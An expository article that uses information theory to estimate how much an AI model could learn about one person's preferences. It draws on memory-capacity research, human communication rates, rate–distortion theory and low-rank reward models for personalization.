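# How Much an AI Assistant Could Learn About One Person's Preferences

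## Measuring knowledge of a person's preferences in bits

An AI assistant that drafts a person's letters, picks her films or books her travel has to predict what she would choose. It can draw on her ratings, clicks and conversations, and on what other people tend to want. Information theory provides a unit, the bit, for measuring how much these sources reveal about her. The engineer Claude Shannon founded the theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which set out to measure what a telegraph or telephone line can carry. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. Bits make it possible to compare the information in sources as different as a star rating, a spoken sentence and a year of viewing history.

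### What a preference is

Philosophers and economists use "preference" to mean a comparison in which someone ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference belongs to a particular agent and concerns value, not fact. Enough comparisons form an ordering of outcomes. The ordering is complete if, for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, for example, a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. An ordering with both properties can usually be represented by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers has meaning, while a cardinal one also records how strong each preference is. Theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have inferred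 this strength from choices between lotteries.

Real people's preference orderings have gaps. A shopper who knows which of five coats she wants need not rank the other four. Some gaps can be filled in only one way when the person reflects. Others could be filled in several ways, or may never be filled, as when someone cannot weigh the loss of the pyramids against the extinction of the giant panda. If a gap could be filled in several ways, there is not yet a fact about how the person would fill it for an assistant to learn.

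Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish between tastes, standing values and momentary wants. A woman who has chosen salt and vinegar crisps over plain for twenty years has a taste for them. Her wish to keep her blood pressure down is a standing value, and her urge to eat one more crisp is a momentary want that is gone by morning. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses the same snack to explain its model of online platforms. In the model, a person has an impulsive self that takes the next crisp however many came before, and a long-run self that has a target number in mind, possibly zero. The model treats the long-run self's preferences as the real ones.

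The number of bits an assistant learns about a person's preferences depends on whether "preference" means a momentary want, a taste or a standing value. Seeing someone reach into a bag of snacks gives a good deal of information about the want, some about the taste and hardly any about the value. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, define a preference as a consistent tendency to behave as if one valued a thing, positively or negatively. This definition suits measurement because a consistent tendency shows up again when the person is asked again, but it treats a passing urge for a snack as noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are basic, since people construct them from reasons and values.

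### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is before learning anything. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A teletype machine with 32 equally likely symbols, for example, sends five bits per symbol. Suppose an assistant ordering lunch gives soup a probability of 1/2, salad 1/3 and a sandwich 1/6. The entropy is 1.46 bits, a little less than the 1.58 bits of three equally likely options. Splitting the choice into two questions gives the same total. The first question, whether to order soup, has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time the answer is no, and the second question, salad or sandwich, has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the total is 1 + ½ × 0.92 = 1.46 bits.

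Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) illustrates this with playing cards. The suit of a random card has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits, so colour gives 1 bit of information about suit. Learning that it is a seven gives no information about suit, because every suit has a seven. An observation also adds less when it overlaps with earlier ones. A second report that the card is red adds zero bits, and a tenth western in a viewing history adds little to the evidence of a taste for westerns.

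The preference information in something a person says or does is the mutual information between it and her preferences. Calculating it requires a good estimate of how often each preference occurs together with each statement or action, and Chodrow warns that analysts seldom have such an estimate. Preferences are especially difficult because nobody can observe them directly. Most figures for preference information are therefore bounds, or results that hold only under a particular model's assumptions.

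Because of noise, a thousand answers rarely provide a thousand bits. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 equally likely zeros and ones a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, which is 1,000 minus the 81 bits of uncertainty that remain after reception. Subtracting only the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong. If the output had no relation to the input, half the symbols would still arrive correct by chance, but the line would transmit no information.

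Channel capacity is the most mutual information a noisy channel allows, however it is used. The same calculation applies to a person answering yes/no questions. If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits. If one in four is wrong, the maximum falls to 0.19 bits, so answers that are mostly right can still carry little information.

### What a log holds

Whatever an assistant does with its observations afterwards, the data-processing inequality sets a ceiling on the result. Let X be a person's preferences, Y the log of what she did, and Z any summary, profile or prediction that software computes from Y alone. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof is short. The log and the summary together carry some total amount of information about X, and there are two ways to add it up: the log first and then whatever the summary adds, or the summary first and then whatever the log adds.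 On the first count the summary adds zero, because it came from the log. On the second the log adds zero or more. So the summary alone can never exceed the log alone. (Kluver and colleagues use the inequality to bound what a film rating reveals by how well two ratings of the same film agree.)

The inequality has an apparent exception. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that it can fail when information means what a learner with imperfect knowledge can get out of the data. In its counterexample, an outcome depends on how far a count lies above or below its average, which the learner does not know. Subtracting the average makes the count more useful to the learner. Similarly, fourteen cooking videos a month mean little to someone who doesn't know whether five or forty is normal. But whoever subtracts the average must already know it, so the extra knowledge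 comes from outside the data. In the same way, a better model can use knowledge of other people to extract more from an old log, but the information that she put there stays the same.

The size of a log in storage, its information content and its preference information are different quantities. Suppose a video service writes a 1,000-byte record for every second of playback, and a customer watches two hours a day for a year. The log comes to about 2.6 gigabytes, but it can be made much smaller by compression because almost every record repeats the one before it. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, and machine records are far more so. If the customer watched ten videos a day from a catalogue of a million, naming each one would take at most 20 bits, and the year's titles would fit into 73,000 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Start and stop times would not add many kilobytes.

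The log contains even less information about her preferences, because it also depends on what the service promoted, who else was in the room and when she got home from work. No observation can carry more information about something than that thing's entropy. If taste in video came in 1,000 equally likely varieties, for example, a log of any length could hold at most about 10 bits about hers, or one bit for every two billion that this log takes up in storage. A finer description of taste would raise the limit, but the size of the log doesn't indicate by how much.

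Engineers who build personalised models have to make the same separation in practice. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) compresses a user's past interactions through an information bottleneck, a training method that penalises a summary for every bit it keeps, which favours keeping only what helps the model adapt to that user. The summary is judged by whether it produces the right behaviour on other interactions from the same user, which the encoder never saw. The paper notes that a summary can still encode details of particular interactions that have no bearing on preference.

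### The population prior

An assistant can usually predict some of a person's preferences from data about other people, before seeing any of her own. These predictions are the population prior. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) compare an AI model to a decompression program that expands a short description into a full one. Their example is a request for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree, which doesn't specify the robot's colour or the kind of tree. The model fills in these details with what people usually want.

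An assistant with a good prior needs only the bits that distinguish this person from the rest. If 95% of people want an answer in their own language, asking about it yields 0.29 bits on average. A question that splits people evenly yields 1 bit, as much as three or four questions like the first. The answer to the language question provides only 0.07 bits if the person is among the 95%, since it confirms what the assistant would have guessed, but 4.3 bits if the person is among the other 5%.

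Park and colleagues show that choosing the number of questions to maximise average satisfaction can fail people with minority tastes. In their model, users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each user departs from the group's taste on any given feature with some fixed probability. Each question lowers a user's satisfaction by as much as one correct guess raises it. When nine users in ten belong to the same group and a task has few features, asking nothing maximises average satisfaction however reliable the answers would be, and the tenth user gets what the other nine want. They also ran a simulation using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, in which each question lowered satisfaction by 0.3 of what a correct guess added. Four questions gave the best average result. The best number rose to nine under a welfare measure that gave extra weight to badly served users,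 and to all ten under a heavier weighting.

A prior can also be wrong for the people an assistant is serving. The size of the error can be measured as the divergence between the distribution the assistant assumes and the true one. If the assistant assumes the 95–5 split in an office where half the staff want another language, its average surprise per person is 1.2 bits higher than if it had assumed the true split. A larger sample of the general population would not correct this error, because the office differs from that population.

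Most deployed preference training produces something close to a population prior, a model that learns from many people's preferences together without adapting to any one of them. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) observes that existing methods for learning from clicks and comparisons capture the preferences of a platform as a whole, and it names sparse feedback as the obstacle to doing better for each user. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes fine-tuning from human preferences for treating them as the same across people and fixed over time.

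### From utilities to choices

To learn utilities from behaviour, an assistant needs a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It covers pairwise comparisons, judgements of which of two options is better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The chance of choosing one option over another depends only on their difference in utility. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, while differences of 1, 2 and 3 give the option with higher utility a 73%, 88% and 95% chance. The model is the two-option case of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility times a "rationality parameter". Choices are random when this parameter is zero and approach perfect consistency as it grows. The formula above absorbs the parameter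 into the units of u, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a person who cares mildly and answers carefully from one who cares a lot and answers carelessly.

The rule also treats inconsistency as random noise, but framing effects and loss aversion push answers consistently in one direction. In addition, no set of utilities can reproduce a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that cycles arise easily when a different feature decides each comparison. Pairwise labels are still used despite these weaknesses. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) uses them for training. Each round produces two responses to a prompt and a label, +1 or −1, for which is better. A label with two values holds at most one bit, however long the responses are.

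### Three candidate limits

If an assistant had ten times as much data about one person, how much more it learned about their preferences would depend on what had limited its learning before.

The simplest candidate for what limits the assistant's learning is data volume, the number of observations it has about the person. If data volume is the limit, each tenfold increase would bring clear gains, though modest ones in bits. Ten times as many independent observations of a fixed quantity cut the typical error by a factor of about 3.2, which works out to 1.7 bits for each quantity. Going from 1,000 observations to 10,000 therefore adds the same number of bits as going from 100 to 1,000.

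Elicitation is getting a person to reveal her preferences by asking for ratings, choices or statements. Elicitation bandwidth is the preference information gained per second of her time. If each answer takes five seconds and one in ten is wrong, an hour of questions yields at most about 380 bits. If bandwidth is the limit, a log ten times longer changes little, since it mostly repeats the old one. Ten times as many answers would help a great deal, but giving them would take her ten hours. Implicit feedback is the evidence she leaves through clicks, edits and rephrased requests, without being asked anything. It takes no extra time, so how much this limit matters depends on how much preference information such feedback carries.

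An assistant's accuracy should plateau because people's answers are unstable. Kluver and colleagues point to a "magic barrier" in the accuracy of recommender systems, which exists because users rate inconsistently and no algorithm can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat. Repeating a question can reduce some of the resulting error. If errors are independent and occur one time in ten, asking three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to 2.8%. Repetition does not correct for drift, a lasting change in the preferences themselves. If drift is what limits accuracy, an assistant using only the most recent tenth of the data should do about as well as one using all of it, and possibly better.

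These limits can also interact. An assistant can collect data from a million people in a day, but data about one person accumulates only as she goes about her life. At a steady rate, collecting ten times as much data as one year provides takes ten years, and by then the early entries may describe tastes she no longer has.

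## How much a person remembers and how fast a person can communicate

An assistant cannot learn more bits about a person's preferences than those preferences contain. If they were all stored in her memory, its size would limit how many bits there were to learn, and her speaking or typing speed would limit how fast she could communicate them. Researchers have estimated both memory size and communication speed, and their figures for memory range from about a hundred megabytes to fifty terabytes, largely because their methods measure different things.

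### Counting synapses

One approach estimates the brain's storage capacity from its physical structure. Most neuroscientists think memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each, enough to distinguish 32 strengths, to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. The paper gives this as about 50 terabytes, though the exact conversion is 62.5. Adding a few bits for each of the brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells would barely change the total.

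The result is a loose upper bound because it treats every combination of synaptic strengths as a possible memory, and most combinations would not make a working brain. The number of synapses is also uncertain. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* puts it at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, while Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, reports estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Merkle also notes that the brain is highly redundant, so many synapses may add nothing to its capacity. Counting neurons instead of synapses changes the answer far more. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* does this and arrives at 1,000 to 10,000 megabytes, at least 5,000 times less than 50 terabytes.

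Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, lists evidence that synapses may not be the only place where memories are stored. In the hippocampus, most spines (the small outgrowths where synapses form) are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last a lifetime. Fruit flies that learned to avoid an odour as larvae still avoid it after metamorphosis, which takes the relevant synapses apart. If neurons also keep memories in their nuclei, as Cook speculates, then 50 terabytes is not strictly an upper bound, though this matters less because people take in far less than that.

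### Measuring what people retain

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated how much people remember without considering the brain's hardware. In Merkle's description, Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took true/false or multiple-choice tests, which can detect even a vague memory. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material, to show how well people could score by intelligent guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was about 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

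The conversion into bits requires an assumption about how memory works. Landauer assumed that memory stores each picture as a random string of bits, according to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). The longer the strings, the less often a new picture will match an old one by accident, so he could infer their length from the error rate. He estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture. For words, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sounds of each.

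*Learning 10,000 Pictures* (Standing, 1973) reports an experiment that shows how the picture method works. Students saw photographs for 5 seconds each, with 0.6-second gaps. Two days later they looked at pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and chose the more familiar. After seeing 1,000 ordinary snapshots, they made an average of 9.2 errors in 80 trials. If memory stores each picture as a random string of bits, a student errs only when the new picture happens to match a stored string and she then guesses wrong. Half of those guesses would be wrong, so accidental matches must have occurred in about 23% of trials. With 1,000 stored strings, that implies each string is about 12 bits long. Storing 12 bits in 5.6 seconds is a rate of 2.1 bits per second, close to Landauer's rate.

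The number of errors is the only measured quantity in this calculation. A single answer that is right 88.5% of the time carries about 0.5 bits, and the rest of the 12 bits comes from the assumption about storage. Still, Mollica and Piantadosi cite a much larger experiment by Brady and colleagues that used the same method and got 13.8 bits per picture. Another study found 10.4 bits for children aged four and six.

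At 2 bits per second, a person awake sixteen hours a day for seventy years would accumulate about 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes. Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over 10⁹ bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten. The multiplication does not account for what people forget after the test, and the tests did not cover skills such as riding a bicycle.

Two years later, the journal *Cognitive Science* published an exchange about the estimate. The title of Lawrence Hunter's detailed critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), implies that the figure measures capacity. Landauer rejected that reading in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The two quantities can differ a great deal. Standing's results suggest that people don't run out of room. His students retained about 770 of 1,000 ordinary pictures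 and 6,600 of 10,000, and the number was still rising at the largest set he tried, though each figure rests on only five students. For an assistant, the amount a person has actually remembered is more useful than their capacity, because unused capacity contains no preferences.

The most detailed estimate for one kind of knowledge is for language. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits (1.5 megabytes) of information about the language, with a range of 0.8 to 41 million bits. Word meanings account for 12 million bits and grammar for about 700. Learning it all by age 18 takes nearly 2,000 bits a day, or about a quarter of an hour of memorising at Landauer's rate.

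Some parts of the total have better evidence than others. To find out what people know about word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 participants which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. The estimate of 12 million bits for word meanings relies on assumptions of 40,000 words, 300 dimensions of meaning per word and 1 bit per dimension. Assuming instead that children are born with the 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words cuts the estimate to about 554,000 bits.

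### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister look at how quickly people can take in information or act on it. They count the different actions a person could have performed in a given time and ignore variation that doesn't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

An expert typist produces 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits and the typist would produce 47 bits per second. But someone who has read the first half of a sentence can often guess the next letter, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that English has an entropy of only about 1 bit per character. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on English being predictable and slow down sharply when the characters are random. Meister explained the figure differently to The Transmitter,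 a neuroscience news site. He said a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) describes a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or a little over 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

Finger speed might limit how fast people type, so Zheng and Meister turned to contests that separate looking from moving. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a recent record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

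Card memorisers have to remember what they see for longer. A shuffled deck can be in about 2²²⁶ different orders. The 2018 record holder studied a deck for 12.74 seconds and recalled it perfectly, starting five minutes after first seeing it. That is about 18 bits per second of study. Memorising random zeros and ones is slower, and the record of 1,467 digits in five minutes is 4.9 bits per second.

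Zheng and Meister use the rate to calculate an upper limit on how much a person could memorise in a lifetime. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, a little under 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's rate, the total would be about 7 gigabytes. The smaller figure is at least ten times Landauer's, partly because nobody memorises around the clock and partly because contestants are making their greatest effort at a task they have practised. The smaller figure is also less than a ten-thousandth of the synapse count. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room for inefficient storage.

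### Objections to the ten bits

Speech appears to be faster than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's table of results includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a hard limit.

The information rate of speech depends on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for sounds and about 13 for words. Zheng and Meister also get 13 for a narrator who reads 160 words a minute, using Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. The two counts differ because a listener who knows the vocabulary and the subject can predict many of the sounds. The count for words is the better guide to preferences, because a diner who orders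 the fish pie reveals the same thing about her tastes however many sounds the order takes.

Another criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks and memories, though, he found the argument "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a response in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

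In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe the body's posture, using fourteen groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. Angle works at Paradromics, which makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in high data rates. His calculation treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely, so it measures how much information a recording of posture could hold and doesn't show that anyone chooses among that many postures.

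Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* how both numbers can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn involves dozens of fine adjustments of grip and muscle, but they all serve the same decision, so the figure of 10 bits per second does not include them. An assistant learning a person's preferences needs to know her decisions. Her posture matters only when it reveals something about those preferences, as when she leans towards the screen.

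A record of a person's decisions can also leave out what she cares about. Angle imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. The player makes a one-bit decision for each picture, and a robot could throw the ball for her. If she came for the fun of throwing, a complete record of her decisions would not show that.

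A lifetime bound based on conscious tasks would be too low if people absorbed a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. Even if the cortex adjusted perfectly, from expecting lines at any angle within 180 degrees to expecting them within 40, it learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for how unconscious experience could supply much more. But the example favours their argument, because the statistics of natural scenes are much the same everywhere in the visual field and therefore take few bits to describe. A liking for the background music of one's childhood might take more bits to describe, and nobody seems to have measured it.

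Some technologists hope to get around slow speech and typing with a direct connection to the brain. Elon Musk has described his implant company Neuralink as a solution to a "bandwidth problem" between people and AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could handle just as well. Jiang is more cautious, because the existing measurements all come from people acting through their bodies and can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Even if there is one, a word that a decoder picks up from the brain's language system may be only one of several that the person is considering, so she would still have to confirm that she meant it. The same would apply to a preference decoded before she had made up her mind.

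### From memory to preferences

A person's preferences may well amount to at most a few gigabytes, but that number is of little use, and the argument for it from these figures has gaps. The argument is that her preferences are part of what she remembers, and she remembers at most a few gigabytes.

Most memories aren't preferences. Standing's striking pictures included a dog with a pipe in its mouth, which a student could recognise without liking. The millions of bits that go into knowing English are mostly the same for every speaker, so they belong to the population prior and reveal little about any one person. Even a memory that shapes a preference usually contains far more information than the preference itself. Someone who got food poisoning from oysters at a restaurant may remember the tablecloth, the weather and who paid, but an assistant ordering her dinner only needs to know that she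 avoids oysters. No study in this literature measures what share of memory bears on preference. If the share were 1%, a purely illustrative figure, preferences would take up 10 million of Landauer's 10⁹ bits.

Some preferences don't come from memory. Cook cites cage-bred laboratory mice that run for cover when they see images of possible predators, although only their distant ancestors could have met one. People presumably have inborn likes and aversions too, and the genome limits how much information these can contain. Zheng and Meister allow 2 bits for each of its 3 × 10⁹ bases, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The genome and lifetime learning together still come to less than 5 gigabytes. The part that matters for one person is much smaller, because human genomes differ at only a tiny fraction of sites and whatever people share belongs to the prior.

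Other preferences come from the state of the body. A traveller with a stiff knee wants an aisle seat, and she may stop wanting one when the knee heals. Her memory and genome may contain nothing about the seat until she has to choose one. So even with the genome added, the estimate is not a bound on everything that decides her choices.

Counting the choices a person could make is a poor way to estimate how much she has stored. Suppose she always prefers the cheaper of two flights that land before noon. For 1,000 such flights, this rule determines her choice in all 499,500 possible pairs. An arbitrary ranking of the flights would take about 8,500 bits to write down, but the rule fits in a sentence of about fifty characters, or roughly 50 bits at Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character of English. An assistant that learns the rule can predict choices she has never considered, if it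 can look up the prices.

The assistant can also look up facts that she doesn't remember or never knew. If her rule is to stay wherever her sister recommends, it is as short as the one about flights, but her choices of hotel depend on what her sister knows. Predicting them could take more information than she has ever stored about hotels. Her memory limits the length of the rule but not the number of facts it depends on.

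Memory capacity can therefore put an upper limit on the part of a person's preferences that she has learned and carries with her. That limit is just under 4 gigabytes by Zheng and Meister's figure and a few hundred megabytes by Landauer's. The true amount could be thousands or millions of times smaller. A person who gives a yes/no answer every five seconds, with one in ten wrong, can convey at most 380 bits an hour. At that rate, 10⁹ bits would take 300 years without a break and 3,000 bits would take a working day, and estimates of memory are compatible with both amounts.

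The rates for speech and typing are more helpful, because a sentence can't carry more information about preferences than it carries in total. At 13 bits per second, an hour of talk contains at most about 47,000 bits, and an hour of typing at the average speed about 15,000. Even if she talked only about hotels, most of those bits would describe the hotels rather than her preferences. A listener who already knows her gets fewer bits from the same words, because he can predict more of them, but he also needs fewer. Jiang notes that a short sentence can draw on a lot of shared knowledge, and "the usual, please" is enough for a waiter who remembers last week's order. The ceiling for an hour of typing is still 40 times the ceiling for an hour of yes/no answers, so an assistant that asks only yes/no questions will be limited by its questions long before it is limited by her typing speed.

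## How many bits a description of one person's preferences needs

A lifetime's memory could hold almost any amount of preference information, so a tighter estimate has to come from counting the preferences themselves. The number of bits needed depends on how much structure the preferences have and how many mistakes are acceptable. Thirty bits might be enough if the preferences are highly structured and some mistakes are allowed, but without any structure or room for error, even one person's preferences about the contents of a single house would take too many bits to write down.

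### Rankings and bundles

If preferences have no structure, every ranking of n options is equally likely, and describing one takes log₂(n!) bits. Twenty holiday destinations have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so a traveller's ranking of them takes about 61 bits. A pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, so an assistant would have to ask at least 62 questions, or about 115 if one answer in ten is wrong. At five seconds each, 115 questions take just under ten minutes. Most of that effort would be wasted on someone who takes two holidays a year, because describing her favourite destination takes only 4.3 bits, and describing her top three in order takes 12.7.

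Preferences over combinations of goods can take far more bits to describe, because the value of one good can depend on what else a person has. A tent is worth more with a sleeping bag, and a second tent is worth less than the first. If the values can be anything, describing them takes a table with an entry for each of the 2ᵐ combinations of m goods. Ten goods need 1,024 entries and thirty need over a billion. At an assumed 3 bits per entry, the table for thirty goods takes about 3 billion bits, more than a person could memorise in seventy years at Landauer's rate. So nobody has memorised an arbitrary table of that size. A person's preferences among combinations of thirty goods either follow from something much shorter or do not exist until she has to choose.

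*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that people sometimes must communicate the whole table. Suppose two sisters are dividing thirty objects from their parents' house, and each knows only her own values. Any procedure guaranteed to find the division with the highest total value must also reveal a price for each of the 2³⁰ − 1 bundles. That takes at least as much communication as one sister describing her values completely, even if both are honest. Accepting a worse division may not help much. The sisters could give everything to whichever of them values the whole collection more, but guaranteeing a larger share of the possible value than this still takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of objects.

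This result covers the worst case, in which the sisters' values can take any form. If the objects are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a buyer want less of another, one price per object is enough and the communication stays manageable. If we assume only that each extra object adds less value than the one before, solving the problem exactly still takes exponential communication. One person choosing for herself also has an easier task than two people dividing things. If she can have any bundle she likes, naming her favourite takes 30 bits, a yes or no for each object. An assistant needs the rest of the table only if it has to find her next-best choice and doesn't know beforehand which bundles will be available.

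### Weights and features

The simplest useful structure is a weighted sum. A person looking for a flat might care about ten features, including rent, light, noise and distance from work. Her utility for a flat is then the sum of its scores on those features, each multiplied by a weight. If 3 bits are enough for each weight, which allows eight levels, the whole description takes 30 bits. The ten features and the 3 bits are illustrative assumptions, but they show how short a description can be when the features are well chosen. Thirty bits can distinguish about a billion people, and an assistant that can look up each flat's features could use this description to rank every flat in a city.

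A weighted sum cannot represent the preferences of someone who wants a balcony only if the street is quiet. Including a weight for every pair of features would cover such cases, but it would add 45 weights and bring the total to 165 bits. Allowing every combination of ten yes/no features would require the table of 1,024 entries again.

Decision analysts use structure between these extremes. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a model of the choices pregnant women face about testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Each outcome combines the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. More than 70 combinations are realistic. If a woman's utility is a sum of parts that each depend on only some of these attributes, 27 numbers describe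 it. At 3 bits each, again an assumption, that would be 81 bits.

### What precision costs

Allowing some mistakes shortens a description further. Rate–distortion theory, another of Shannon's inventions, gives the fewest bits that keep mistakes below a chosen level. The "rate" is the length of the description and the "distortion" is the average cost of its errors. If X is a person's preferences and X̂ is the assistant's version of them, then

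R(D) = the smallest I(X;X̂) for which the average distortion is at most D.

Suppose she has 1,000 independent yes/no preferences, on each of which people split evenly. An exact description takes 1,000 bits. If the assistant may get 10% of them wrong, the description could record 800 and leave the assistant to guess the other 200, about half of which it would get right. But according to the theory, 531 bits are enough. The assistant and whoever writes the description share a huge list of standard profiles, chosen so that nearly everyone agrees with at least one of them on 90% of the questions. The description then only needs to identify that profile. If 25% of the answers may be wrong, 189 bits are enough.

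For weights, the usual illustration assumes a bell-shaped distribution across people. Each weight then needs a number of bits equal to log₂ of the ratio of the spread among people to the acceptable error. Three bits reduce the typical error to an eighth of the spread, and each further bit halves it. Some weights need no bits. For example, if people's dislike of spelling mistakes varies by less than the acceptable error, the assistant can use the population average for everyone.

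Finding an approximately best allocation can take far fewer bits than finding the exact best one. Nisan and Segal consider identical items, so a buyer cares only about how many she gets. Finding the exact best allocation of L items takes L numbers, but getting within any fixed margin of it takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of L.

These figures measure the shortest description that someone who already knew the preferences could write. A person answering questions doesn't know the list of standard profiles and would usually have to give far more than 531 answers to convey 531 useful bits.

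### Low-rank reward models

Engineers who personalise language models have built something like the list of standard profiles from data about other people. They start from a reward model, a program that scores a possible response by how much people would like it. An ordinary reward model is a pooled model with one score for everyone. A low-rank reward model instead computes several scores for each response and lets each person weight them differently:

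r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the response, the φs are base functions that everyone shares, and the λs are one person's weights. "Low-rank" describes a table with one row per person and one column per pair of responses. If a few underlying tastes explain most of the disagreement between people, every row is approximately a mixture of the same few patterns, and the table has far fewer independent rows than people.

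*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PReF. It first collects pairwise comparisons from many people, recording who made each one. Standard matrix factorisation finds rough patterns in the table of comparisons, and further training turns these into base functions that can score responses nobody has compared. The base functions then stay fixed. When a new user compares a few pairs of responses, PReF fits only her weights on these functions, using the Bradley–Terry model. It chooses each pair to reduce uncertainty about her weights. In the paper's tests, 15 answers about pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 about random pairs. The weighted score then steers the language model towards responses she should like, without retraining it.

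Most of the PReF tests used simulated users. In one, a language model played 84 people, each with two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as formal or informal and verbose or concise. A reward model trained only on one user's answers needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, while PReF needed about a twenty-fifth as many. After ten answers from a new user, a judge model playing that user chose the personalised response over the original 83% of the time. After twenty answers, this rose only to 85%.

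Ten yes/no answers carry at most 10 bits. PReF used eight base functions in this test, so the answers supplied little more than one bit per weight. The rest of its information about what makes a response formal or verbose came from other users' comparisons, of which the dataset had 8,400. The test was also easier than learning a real person's preferences, because the simulated users came from a list of 84. Telling 84 people apart takes only log₂ 84, or 6.4 bits, so ten good answers could in principle have identified each simulated user.

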